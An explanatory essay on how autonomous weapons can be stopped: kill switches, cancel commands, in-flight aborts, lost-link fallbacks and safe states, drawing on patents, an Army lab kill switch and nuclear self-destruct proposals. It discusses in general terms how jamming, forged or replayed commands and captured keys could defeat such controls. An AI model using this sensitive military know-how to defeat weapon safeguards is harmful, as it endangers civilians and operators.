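# Kill switches and command cancellation for autonomous weapons, and the limits of fallback behaviour under misidentification

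## What it means to stop an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A simple example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Newer weapons fly and compare camera images with stored patterns of vehicles or buildings.

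A person switches on an autonomous weapon, but something in the surroundings sets off the attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how this works. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a target such as one type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Someone who learns after activation that a bus has driven into the area can act on that knowledge only if there is a way to stop the weapon, popularly called a kill switch.

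Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that by late 2026 both sides of the war in Ukraine routinely used drones that finish an attack on a target an operator has designated. In UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, a Ukrainian presidential adviser claimed that dozens of Russian drones able to find their own targets appeared daily near Zaporizhzhia.

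### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the series of actions that ends in an attack a "detect-to-engage sequence" or "kill chain". Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, wrote *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report lists the functions in the kill chain that machines have taken over, including acquiring and tracking possible targets, identifying and ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition to its target.

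An attack by an autonomous weapon can be described in six steps. A drone that hunts armoured vehicles, for example, first detects an object that stands out from the background. It then identifies the object by assigning it to a class, such as tank or lorry, and selects it by singling out that tank and not the one beside it. A person or a program then decides that the attack will go ahead. At release, a missile leaves its rail or, if the drone is itself the munition, the drone begins its final dive. Impact ends the engagement, meaning one attack on one target from selection to effect.

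Military procedure has more steps than this, and most take place before any weapon is in the air. In the NATO doctrine Sari describes, analysts locate and describe a planned target, reviewers check the intelligence and whether the target is lawful, and commanders approve a ranked list. Just before the attack, the operator must still obtain "positive identification" by establishing that the object in the sights is the one on the list. With an autonomous weapon, humans choose a category of target and the weapon finds the individual target, so the machine makes this final check. Diplomats draw the same distinction. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (2025), the Geneva body that negotiates on lethal autonomous weapons, wrote in its December 2025 draft that a weapon can still count as autonomous if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. A United Nations transcript of the September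 2026 session records the explanation that picking a class of targets differs from picking the target.

A person's role depends on how control of the weapon is arranged. A CNAS statement (April 2015) gives the usual definitions. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for a person to approve the next action. With a human "on the loop", the machine carries on, but the person can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene.

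| Step | Human approval (in the loop) | Human supervision (on the loop) | Human absent (out of the loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine or human | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine suggests a class, human checks it | Machine, with the result on the operator's screen | Machine |
| Select | Human | Machine, unless the operator objects | Machine |
| Decide | Human consents, and the machine holds until then | Machine proceeds unless the operator objects | Machine, within limits a human set at activation |
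| Release | On the human's order | Machine, with a last chance to halt it | Machine |
| Impact | Munition often homes in alone | Munition often homes in alone | Munition homes in alone |

If an operator is distracted, confused or cut off and does nothing, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, but a supervised weapon does. Patriot and Aegis, the American air-defence systems, have supervised modes because a large missile raid would overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. Work adds that both systems can revert quickly to human control.

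Weapons do not always stay in one column. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian attack drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Its operator may have approved the target and still have no part in what follows. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that the labels are also not agreed legal classes, and that actual control depends partly on whether an operator can intervene before the engagement.

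Work thinks that this is often acceptable, and that a general duty to keep a human able to deactivate the weapon at every step would be a mistake. His example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, and he fears that commanders would use cruder unguided weapons instead. The argument is good for that bomb, because a human has picked out the group of vehicles underneath it. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches a wide area for a long time, such as LOCAAS, an American loitering munition that Work also discusses. LOCAAS could search a box of 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of unintended engagements, or attacks on unintended targets, too high.

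### Four controls that share a name

A cancel command withdraws an order already given and leaves the weapon usable. For example, the operator of a ship's gun can call off fire at one approaching aircraft, and the gun stays ready for the next. The ICRC reports that crews can cancel or suspend attacks by such guns, and by the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a tank. Cancelling does not correct whatever caused the mistake, however. If software has taken an airliner for a missile, the same software will classify the next radar contact after the shot is cancelled.

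A munition can be aborted in flight, after release, only if it can still receive a signal and steer. A bullet can do neither, and LOCAAS had no data link through which an operator could call it off. According to Work, a link would have added cost and opened new vulnerabilities. Without one, LOCAAS fit poorly with the rule, later set out in US Directive 3000.09, that a weapon unable to finish its engagement in the intended time should break off or ask for human input. An aborted munition also still carries a live warhead, which has to come down somewhere.

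Strictly speaking, a kill switch disables a whole weapon, or a group of weapons, whatever they are doing. The case people usually cite is the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots. The military news site Defense One (2015) points out that the US crews had physical access to the system and could disable it before it did so again. Without that access, a faulty or hacked system could have gone on attacking until it ran out of ammunition or somebody destroyed it, and the article suggests that software kill switches might help. A switch that reaches many weapons at once is useful because one fault can recur in every copy of a system (Scharre, 2018). But operators use such a switch only after a failure becomes apparent, and the Patriot's failure became apparent when it shot down an aircraft.

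A munition may self-destruct without an operator's command when a timer runs out or its fuel is nearly gone. Self-neutralisation instead makes the explosive unable to fire. The ICRC asks for one or the other "where necessary", separately from human intervention and deactivation. In some systems a person decides whether to trigger destruction, as at rocket launch sites, where safety officers can blow up a rocket that strays off course.

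These controls fail in different ways, so saying only that a weapon "has a kill switch" is not very informative. A weapon may have a switch that reliably shuts down the launcher but no way to recall a missile after launch.

### Why a stopped weapon is not a stopped machine

The idea of a kill switch comes from machinery. An emergency stop on a lathe halts the machine as fast as possible, even if that damages it. Engineers wire the button so that a broken cable also stops the lathe. This works because a stopped lathe hurts nobody. An automated car is a harder case, but braking or pulling over is usually safer for everyone than continuing.

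A weapon's safe state is the condition it enters after a cancellation or a fault. Designers can choose among holding fire, circling, landing and self-destruction, but each can cause harm in some circumstances. A ship's gun that holds fire lets an incoming missile through. A circling drone is exposed to air defences and drains its battery while it waits for the operator's decision. A drone that lands may leave an armed warhead in a village street or give the enemy a working example to study. In Ukraine, specialists recovered terrain images and targeting code from the unencrypted computer of a wrecked Russian drone, Hindustan Times reports. Self-destruction prevents capture, but the weapon explodes wherever it happens to be.

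Stopping a weapon can also let its target escape. LOCAAS was developed in response to missile crews who fired and then drove off, and a weapon that broke off its attack to wait for advice would often have lost them. Commanders therefore have a stronger motive than factory managers to make the stop hard to trigger. A switch that overrides safety features so that equipment keeps running in combat is called a "battleshort".

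In war, the enemy often deliberately causes lost link, the loss of radio or other contact between operator and weapon. If designers copied the lathe and made the weapon stop at every lost link, anyone with a jammer could switch it off. If the weapon attacks anyway, jamming removes human control instead. Scharre's slides frame the general question as whether a system is fail-safe or "fail-deadly", and under jamming a designer may have to choose between a weapon that is useless and one that nobody can call back.

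Even in factories, safety engineers class the emergency stop as a complement to the main safeguards, such as fixed guards, because it does nothing until a person has recognised the danger and acted. Autonomous weapons have had similar safeguards. The ICRC observes that most autonomous weapons in service attack missiles, radars or warships, and work where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Almost all also have an operator who can intervene in real time. Since these protections come together, the decades of use that Work cites to show that these weapons are safe are rather weak evidence of what the operator's stop would achieve alone in a town.

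### The design and what it relies on

This design relies mainly on a human operator's ability to stop the weapon. The operator monitors an armed robot, drone or missile that can select and attack targets by itself. If the operator sees something wrong, they cancel the last command, and the weapon drops the attack and returns to a safe state until it receives a new order. Under this form of human supervision, the attack goes ahead unless the operator acts. Fallback behaviour is what the weapon is programmed to do when an order is cancelled, its communications link fails or its own checks fail.

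For the design to prevent a wrongful attack, four conditions have to hold together.

A stop command works only if it reaches the weapon. Jamming, distance and terrain can all block the signal, and some weapons have no way to receive it. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antenna for communicating with an operator.

A cancel command can prevent the harm only if the operator sends it by the point of no return, which comes before impact. If impact is due at time *T*, the command takes *d* seconds to reach the weapon and the weapon takes *r* seconds to turn aside, the point of no return is *T* − *d* − *r*. An operator who needs *h* seconds to recognise a mistake and react must have the evidence on screen by *T* − *d* − *r* − *h*. If, to use modest invented figures, the signal takes half a second, the turn two seconds and the operator three, the evidence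 must appear at least 5.5 seconds before impact. A bus that comes into view five seconds before impact would appear too late for the operator to prevent the harm.

To stop a mistaken attack, the operator must notice the error, which requires spare attention and a picture clear enough to show that the weapon is wrong. There must also be an order whose cancellation would stop the attack. Suppose the last command was to search a valley for tanks, and the weapon is now diving on a tractor. No one gave an order about the tractor, so a useful cancel command has to call off the whole search, or the weapon must be able to accept a veto on a single object.

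The safe state must be safe for the people near the weapon when it is stopped, which is a stronger requirement than being safe on average.

Even if each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The conditions are probably not independent, however. A jammer that blocks the cancel command often blocks the video as well, so the operator loses both the ability to stop the weapon and the video that could show a need to stop it.

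## How a cancel command reaches the weapon and takes effect

When an operator presses the cancel control, the control unit turns the press into a short digital message and should add proof of who sent it, usually a code computed from a secret key. A radio sends the message to the weapon, either directly or through a satellite. The weapon's receiver passes it to the mission computer, which checks the proof, works out which action to stop and sends new instructions to the steering, the motor or the fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. For the command to take effect, those instructions must physically turn a fin, stop a motor or keep the fuze safe.

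Designers can route the last part of this path through the drone's guidance processing or through separate hardware. *Multimode Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Miralles, 2015), a patent that belongs to the American drone maker AeroVironment, describes a drone that handles the command with the same onboard processing that steers it at its target. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a separate unit added to test drones at the US Army Research Laboratory. The unit has its own battery, radio and processor, and it cuts the power to the drone's flight controller.

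Miralles's design is a cancel command that goes through the guidance processor. It can turn the drone away and leave it usable, but the command is lost if that processor has failed. The laboratory's design is a kill switch, a separate unit that still works when the flight controller has failed but can only bring the drone down.

### Which states accept a cancellation

An autonomous weapon can be modelled as a machine that moves between a few states, and the same message has a different effect in each.

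| State | What the weapon is doing | What a cancel command can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Holding, with no attack under way | Clear any order in the queue |
| Searching | Scanning an area for objects that match its target profile | End the search |
| Tracking | Following one object | Drop that object |
| Committed | Preparing to fire or dive at the object | Halt the launch or the dive, if it arrives in time |
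| Released | Missile in flight, or drone in its final dive | Turn the munition away, if it has a receiver and room to turn |

Until release, any weapon with a working link can accept a cancellation. After release, the answer depends on the munition.

The state the weapon returns to after a cancellation also matters. Miralles's drone goes from "terminal homing", its final run at the target, back to searching, and it can then home in again. If it mistook a bus for an army lorry, it may well choose the same bus again. A cancellation that sent the drone back to waiting, or removed the bus from its list of possible targets, would prevent this. Whether "cancel the last command" has either effect depends on what the last command was.

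A smaller problem is that link delays can make a cancel message arrive before the order it refers to. The weapon then has nothing to cancel, and it accepts the order when it arrives. Designers can prevent this by numbering every order and including that number in the cancellation, so the weapon can recognise the late order and reject it.

### The Army Research Laboratory's kill switch

Marshall and Everson built their system because the laboratory wanted to fly many drones at once. The laboratory's safety rules required an observer and an operator for every drone, which becomes impractical with a swarm. It can also be hard to see which drone in a swarm has gone wrong.

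The parts are cheap and commercial. The ground station is a weatherproof case with switches, lights, a radio and an Arduino, a small processor board. Each drone carries an "air unit" with the same type of radio, another Arduino, a battery and a relay, an electrically controlled switch in the power line to the flight controller. When the air unit receives a kill message, it opens the relay, cutting power to the flight controller, and the drone crashes. The laboratory accepted the damage because it considered a drone flying away to be worse.

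One operator can control eight drones. A numbered switch cuts power to a single drone, and a "kill-all" switch cuts power to every drone when the operator cannot tell which one is at fault. A "revive-all" switch restores power. This does not save a drone in the air, because its flight controller restarts disarmed and the drone cannot recover stable flight.

The ground station also sends a "heartbeat" message 6.67 times a second, and each air unit answers with its number. If an air unit misses 15 of these, its light on the panel goes out, so the operator learns of a lost link after a little over two seconds. The air unit's relay stays closed if it loses the signal or its own power, and the drone flies on. This is the reverse of the emergency stop on a lathe, where a broken cable stops the machine. Marshall and Everson chose it so that a failed part in the kill switch would not bring down a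 healthy drone. The choice is reasonable on a closed test range, but a drone that flies away also flies out of reach of the only transmitter that can stop it.

In a bench test with all eight air units, each kill took effect within a fraction of a second, even when the operator threw several switches together. The confirmation lights sometimes lagged because the ground station's radio could not receive every reply at once. An operator who saw only five lights after a kill-all would not know at first whether the other three drones had missed the command or only their replies had not got through.

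Marshall and Everson ran two field tests, using three air units in all. In one, they ran up a drone's rotors on the ground and triggered the kill switch. The flight controller lost power in a fraction of a second, but the rotors spun for about another 2.5 seconds because the motors drew power separately. In the other, they drove an air unit across a field in a truck. The link held to 664 metres, with gaps of up to a few seconds until they adjusted the antenna. They had not tried the switch on a drone in flight and recommended doing so before anyone relied on it.

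For a weapon, the 2.5 seconds matters less than what happens after the power is cut. A drone without power keeps its speed, and if it is already diving it will still come down on or near its target. Marshall and Everson recommend developing a "soft kill" that would let the drone land under control.

### The codified key proposal

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed software that prevents a weapon from firing until the weapon has generated a valid "codified key" for the target. The key is a segmented record containing the identification numbers of the weapon and the target, a time stamp, the sensor readings, labels such as hostile, friendly or neutral, and the keys of other targets nearby. The weapon generates a new key each time it senses a target, even one it has sensed before.

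Each key triggers one of fourteen switching rules. One rule permits a pre-programmed attack, another leaves the attack to a human operator, and another blocks any attack that the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid. If a key triggers more than one rule, a command module registers a "key clash", calls off any action the weapon has not yet carried out, and waits for another key.

Rule 14, the override, comes closest to a cancel command. It replaces a key already in force and switches off the resulting action "if not initiated or finalized", after which the weapon must wait for a new key. The quoted phrase could mean that the rule stops only an action that has not begun, so it cannot reach a missile in flight, or that it also stops an action that is under way but unfinished. Rule 10 clearly covers a missile in flight. In Musandu's example, a missile heading for a man planting a roadside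 bomb detects that the figure is a toddler playing marbles, and aborts. If Rule 14 stops only actions that have not begun, a missile could still abort on its own after launch, when no one could override it.

Waiting for a new key after an override also offers limited protection, because Musandu wants the weapon to generate keys continuously until it has neutralised the target or aborted the attack. The weapon could therefore generate a new key for the same object almost at once, using the same wrong label from the same sensors. None of the fourteen rules gives an operator a lasting veto over attacking a particular object.

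Musandu's paper is only a proposal. It leaves source code out of scope and reports no simulation or trial, so it provides no evidence of how often keys would clash or how quickly an override would take effect.

### Stopping a weapon in flight

After release, the weapon must still have room to turn. Miralles describes the ground that a guided bomb or missile can still reach as the base of a cone, which shrinks as the weapon closes on its target. As a rough estimate, a weapon that swerves with constant sideways acceleration *a* moves ½*at*² off its path in *t* seconds, so it needs √(2*m*/*a*) seconds to miss by *m* metres. At 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of gravity, it needs two seconds to miss by 20 metres and four seconds to miss by 80. This time is the turning time *r* in the point of no return, *T* − *d* − *r*. It increases with the size of the warhead, because a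 larger blast requires a wider miss.

The Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, leaves the most time for a cancel command. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) gives the Block IV version, in service since 2004, a range of 1,600 kilometres at high subsonic speed, so a long flight lasts more than an hour. Controllers can use a two-way satellite link to redirect the missile to one of 15 stored targets or to any GPS coordinates, and it can circle over an area. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a test in which a missile launched from a destroyer photographed the ground, sent the picture to a fleet headquarters and circled while awaiting instructions. The link also reports the missile's health and status, according to conference slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, so controllers have some evidence that the missile can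 still receive their commands.

The Navy's description mentions redirecting the missile but not disarming it or ending its flight harmlessly. A controller who redirects the missile to stop an attack has to send a 1,000-pound-class warhead somewhere empty.

Loitering munitions are drones that circle until there is a target and then crash into it. They leave less time to cancel an attack but turn away more easily. Miralles explains that his drone can climb out of a dive, unlike a falling bomb, because it has a motor and its wings can produce more lift than its weight. In one version of the design, the drone returns to searching if the cancel signal arrives at least two seconds before its closest approach. AeroVironment (2025) advertises a "patented wave-off feature" on its Switchblade munitions, and the operator can commit the drone to an attack again afterwards. The catalogue gives no minimum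 time for a wave-off. At the smaller model's listed sprint speed of 100 miles per hour, the drone covers about 90 metres in two seconds. After a wave-off, the warhead stays on board until the next attack or until the battery runs down after 20 minutes or more.

RPX's *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, an entry in a patent database, records a later AeroVironment claim in which the drone's processor keeps an escape path available during homing, so that an operator's command can still avert the impact. A patent claim defines what an inventor owns and does not prove that the system works. For the drone to strike its target, the escape path must close at some point before impact.

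A laser-guided bomb can be diverted without a radio signal. A seeker in its nose detects laser light reflected from the target, and its fins steer it towards the bright spot. The person holding the laser on the target can move the spot to an empty field, and the bomb will follow it and explode there. This works only if the field is within the area the bomb can still reach, which shrinks as it falls. Switching the laser off works less well, because the bomb then falls roughly where it was already heading.

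Fire-and-forget missiles such as the Javelin, an American anti-tank weapon, lock onto the target before launch and then home in by themselves. The gunner can take cover immediately, which is the main advantage, but cannot call the missile back.

| Weapon | How an operator can stop it | Latest moment | What becomes of the warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk Block IV | Satellite message with a new destination | While the link works and the missile can reach a safe point | Flies on to the new destination |
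| Loitering munition with wave-off | Radio command | Shortly before impact (two seconds in one version of Miralles's design) | Stays on the drone |
| Laser-guided bomb | Moving the laser spot | While the bomb can still reach the new spot | Explodes at the new spot |
| Fire-and-forget missile | None after launch | The trigger pull | Explodes where the missile hits |

### Jamming, forged commands and capture

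A jammer can block a cancel command by drowning out the signal, without imitating the operator. AeroVironment's radio link hops between frequencies, which forces a jammer to spread its power. It also supports AES-256, a strong standard form of encryption, but encryption does not help a jammed message get through. Distance makes links harder to maintain. FlightGlobal quotes a speaker at an American weapons symposium who warned that links to weapons beyond the line of sight were "not going to be easy". At the time, the US Air Force aimed to put a data link on all its future stand-off weapons, which aircraft release far from the target.

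Forgery is the opposite problem, in which the weapon receives a command that its operator never sent. In the laboratory's kill switch, every message is a single byte, which has only 256 possible values, and the air unit's code checks only the value. Unless the radio's own settings block unknown senders, anyone with a matching radio could bring down all eight drones. Marshall and Everson kept the messages short because their radios crashed when more than twenty 19-byte messages arrived together, and a standard 16-byte authentication code would have brought that problem back. They were also working on a guarded test range, where forgery was a minor worry.

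Each cancel command has to carry a counter or time stamp that the weapon will accept only once. Otherwise, because a cancelled weapon stays in use, an enemy could record the first genuine cancellation and replay it during every later attack. A self-destruct command does not need this protection, because a weapon receives it only once.

Designers can also make it harder to resume an attack than to stop one. A forged cancellation usually makes the operator lose a shot, while a forged order to resume could kill people the operator had just spared. The laboratory's system protects its revive message no better than its kill message, so it would be a poor model for an armed drone. But in some weapons a forged cancellation is just as deadly. If an enemy cancels a ship's defensive gun while a missile is approaching, the crew may die.

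Miralles allows the command to come from a third party's vehicle or ground station as well as from the drone's own operator. More people could then stop a mistake, but an enemy would also have more transmitters to imitate or capture.

A captured weapon may contain the keys that protect all the others. Digital signatures reduce this danger because the control station signs each command with a private key that never leaves it, while the weapon stores only the matching public key, which can only check signatures. An enemy who takes a drone apart therefore cannot forge commands, though capturing the control station would still make this possible.

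In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured three divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment from the Iraqi army. Jonathan Zittrain, an American law professor, then argued in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that tanks and missiles should expire on a set date unless satellites send them a coded signal to renew, so that the owner could disable stolen weapons by not renewing them. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, he suggested that the secure links used to fly drones might carry these signals.

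This reverses the laboratory's default, because a weapon that is not renewed eventually stops working. It works against theft, where a delay of days does little harm. It would not stop a mistaken attack that lasts seconds unless the weapon needed renewing every second or so. A jammer could then disable the weapon almost at once.

### The fear that an enemy will use the switch

Zittrain concedes that the greater worry is that a kill switch may work when it should not, for instance after an enemy has hacked it. Military officers have raised the same objection for decades, most prominently about nuclear ballistic missiles.

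Missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio, but Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's land-based nuclear missiles, refused to add them to operational missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who explains that the command feared the Soviet Union would find a way to detonate every missile in flight. General Thomas Power, who had led the command, warned that agents with the right knowledge could use such a mechanism to turn the weapons into duds. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that nuclear missiles still have no self-destruct mechanism and that nobody can recall or retarget them after launch.

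*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) proposes a way to destroy a missile after an unauthorised launch. Frankel noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort to disarm or destroy a missile launched by accident, yet the United States had fielded nothing that could do so. In his scheme, sensors would report every launch to a control centre. If nobody had authorised the launch, the centre would send a code through satellites, and a matching code inside the missile would trigger its destruction. He calculated that a satellite transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough.

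In Frankel's defence against forgery, the code is a random number agreed in advance, so someone who intercepts one code learns nothing about the next. The missile would also accept only a few attempts. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy with 100 guesses would succeed about once in 43 million tries. Operators would replace the codes regularly and encrypt the new ones with a random key that both ends already held. They could split each code between several centres so that no single theft would be enough. They could also keep codes at separate sites, so that a spy at one missile field could threaten only a small part of the force.

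Frankel's last safeguard is a second code, the "disable code", which the control centre could send once a president had irrevocably decided to attack. It would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism, making a stolen destruct code worthless. Frankel concluded that there was no scientific or cryptographic reason to reject the system on grounds of national security. Governments did not adopt it, but Cole (2001) reported in *Strategic Weapons* that former US senator Sam Nunn had proposed self-destruct devices that year as a cheaper protection than missile defence.

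Frankel's reasoning on codes applies to autonomous weapons, but the disable code does not. He wanted to stop unauthorised launches, which would most likely happen in peacetime with communications intact. An autonomous weapon is more likely to attack the wrong target during an authorised operation, with jammers active. Sending a disable code at the start of that operation would remove the operator's control when it might be needed.

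Frankel suggested that a cruise missile's onboard computer could respond to the destruct message by disarming the warhead and turning towards an uninhabited destination, such as an ocean. This is much closer to a cancel command than a mid-air explosion is. He rejected disarming alone for ballistic missiles, although it was the cheapest method, because the country under threat would have to believe that the warhead was disarmed. The operator of a small drone seldom has to convince anyone that its warhead is disarmed.

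There is also less reason to fear that an enemy will use the kill switch on battlefield weapons when each weapon has its own key. A stolen set of destruct codes might deprive a country of its nuclear deterrent, while a forged cancellation would stop only one drone's attack. An enemy gains more from a stolen key as the number of weapons it can stop grows, and responding to a fault shared by every copy of a system might require a single key that can stop the whole fleet.

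Local control is a common compromise. Zittrain considers leaving the switch with the army that receives the weapons, with the government that supplies them, or even with the UN Security Council. Local holders can act fastest and have the fewest keys for a spy to steal. But if a platoon holds the only keys to its own drones, nobody else can stop the drones once the platoon's control station is destroyed.

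## What the weapon does after a cancellation or a lost link

When a shell destroys a platoon's control station, the drones it was flying stay in the air and follow fallback behaviour programmed before launch. A drone also needs a fallback after a cancel command, because the command ends the attack and the drone must then do something else. An operator can still correct a bad fallback after a cancellation, but nobody can after a lost link.

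### What "safe" means in factories and on roads

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes the three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, known in Europe as EN 60204-1. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts, leaving them to stop uncontrolled. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

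Each stop category has a rough counterpart in a weapon. The Army Research Laboratory's kill switch performs a category 0 stop, after which the drone falls. A drone that lands, switches off its motors and makes its fuze safe performs a category 1 stop. A ship's gun that holds fire while its radar keeps tracking performs a category 2 stop, as does a drone that breaks off its attack and circles.

A cancel command leaves the weapon usable, so it usually produces a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on. Machine builders are not allowed to rely on that category when there is danger. *Stop Category*, from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, reserves it for changes of operating mode. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, as a manual from the motor maker JVL notes, and it must override every other function. One reason is that a fault can restart a machine that still has power, just as it can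 make a gun with a round in the chamber fire again.

Cutting the power works on a lathe because the power is what could hurt somebody. A drone in flight can still do harm without power because of its height, speed and explosive. The category 1 stop, a controlled halt, works better for weapons, but only for those that can come to rest, such as a ground robot or a drone with somewhere to land, and not for a missile in flight.

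Another factory rule would transfer well to weapons. Under ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, a stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand where it was triggered, and the reset allows a restart but does not cause one (iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises the 2006 edition). A weapon built this way would stay cancelled until its operator gave a new order. Miralles's drone would not meet the rule, because it goes straight back to searching after a wave-off.

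The engineering association SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stop a self-driving car makes when continuing the journey would make a crash more likely. Depending on the fault, the car may pull onto the hard shoulder or brake in its lane. The term means only that the remaining risk is the smallest available, and reaching that state can itself do harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car run by the American company Cruise hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

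This idea suits weapons better than a fixed list of safe stops because it allows different stops in different places. But a stationary drone is more dangerous than a stationary car because it still has its warhead, and the first people to reach it may be the enemy or children rather than a recovery crew. Road engineers also count the risk to everyone, whereas a weapon's designer has to decide whether to count the risk to people in the target vehicle. That decision depends on whether the weapon identified the vehicle correctly, which nobody can check after the link is lost.

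### The candidate safe states

Holding fire and staying put suits ships' guns and armed ground robots. It needs no navigation and little power, so it still works when most alternatives have failed. It protects people the weapon might otherwise shoot, but leaves whoever it was guarding undefended. If a robot holds fire in a contested street, the first soldier to reach it can also take its machine gun. Letting the robot shoot at people who approach would mean abandoning the hold-fire fallback.

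A drone can circle after a cancellation or a lost link, which spares the target for the time being and gives the operator time to look again or restore the link. But the link will not come back if the drone circles inside the jammed area. In Euromaidan Press (2026), the Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov estimates that one Russian system could block Starlink, the satellite internet service that many drones use, over 20 square kilometres. If that area is a circle, its edge is at most about 2.5 kilometres away, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour could leave within about 90 seconds. It would therefore do better to return to where it last had a signal and circle there. A drone can also circle only until its power runs out. Under the procedures for the Shadow, an American reconnaissance drone, the drone therefore holds over the point where it would be ditched.

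Most civilian drones return home when they lose their link. In DeltaQuad's drone manual, *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives the default as returning after 60 seconds without a link. Returning protects people near the target and saves the drone, but it endangers people at the base if the warhead is armed, and an enemy can follow the drone to its operators. It also reduces range, because a drone with 20 minutes of battery has to turn back after ten. Loitering munitions seldom have this option because, as the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) explains, nobody expects to recover them after launch.

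A drone that depends on satellite positioning may also be unable to find its way home once a jammer has blocked the signal. According to Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), the American company's X10 drone can instead use its cameras to return to a known safe place. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian Geran drones use a related method to reach their targets, comparing the ground with stored images. The same method could guide a drone back if it had enough fuel.

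Landing protects people under the flight path from a falling drone, but the battery problem remains and whoever finds the drone is in danger. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes Russian "sleeper drones" in Ukraine that lie beside supply roads and attack when a vehicle approaches. Soldiers who come across a landed drone therefore have good reason to treat it as an ambush.

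Disarming means making the fuze safe, and a weapon can combine it with any of the other states. It protects people from the explosion but not from the falling drone. A 6-kilogram drone at 200 kilometres per hour carries about 9 kilojoules, more than twice the energy of a bullet leaving a typical military rifle. Some fuzes cannot be made safe again once armed. Even when disarming works, the explosive is still inside, and people on the ground cannot tell that the fuze is safe.

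Diving into an empty area gets rid of the warhead without leaving it for anyone to find. The weapon must know where such an area is and have enough height and fuel to reach it. Its map may also show an area as empty when farmers are working in the fields or soldiers are sheltering in the tree lines between them.

A weapon that destroys itself leaves nothing to capture, provided the charge works. Haywood, reporting from an arms fair in *DSEI 2025*, writes that the Blaze, an interceptor drone from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, destroys itself if it leaves its permitted area, suffers a system failure or loses communication. Fragments from its 800-gram warhead may hit people below. Wreckage alone is also dangerous. Novikov (2026) reports in *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* that debris from Ukrainian drones killed six people in Arkhipo-Osipovka,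 a small town on Russia's Black Sea coast.

A failed self-destruct charge leaves an armed wreck, which is probably the worst outcome for civilians in the long run. A warhead that fails on impact does the same. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, some of the autonomous drones Russia was testing had not exploded and remained intact.

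### The dead man's switch

A kill switch or cancel command works only if a signal arrives, whereas a dead man's switch is triggered when a signal stops. American law requires the blades of a walk-behind mower to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle, and a train brakes if its driver releases a pedal. A drone's dead man's switch is a timer that restarts with every message from the control station. If the timer runs out before another message arrives, the drone goes to its safe state.

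If a weapon is designed to stop when it loses its link, jamming cannot block the stop, because jamming triggers it. The operator can also cancel by ceasing to transmit. But an enemy can stop the weapon too, by jamming the link, without forging a command.

The lost-link timer is hard to set. Marshall and Everson's system only turned off a panel light after two seconds without a signal. If it had cut the power instead, the gaps in their truck test could have brought down a healthy drone. A longer timer avoids such false stops but may not run out before the drone hits its target. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so if it lost the link at that distance, DeltaQuad's 60-second default would not run out before impact. To deal with false alarms, spacecraft try their backup receivers when no command has arrived for a set time. A drone could likewise switch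 frequencies before starting its fallback, if it had a few seconds to spare.

A regular message from the control station also doesn't prove that an operator is paying attention. In 2003 a train driver near Sydney had a fatal heart attack, and the weight of his body held down the dead man's pedal until the train crashed. A control unit that sends "still here" automatically has the same weakness, because it keeps sending the message when the operator has fainted, fled or turned to another screen. Railways addressed this with vigilance devices, which require the driver to respond to a sound at intervals and apply the brakes if the driver doesn't.

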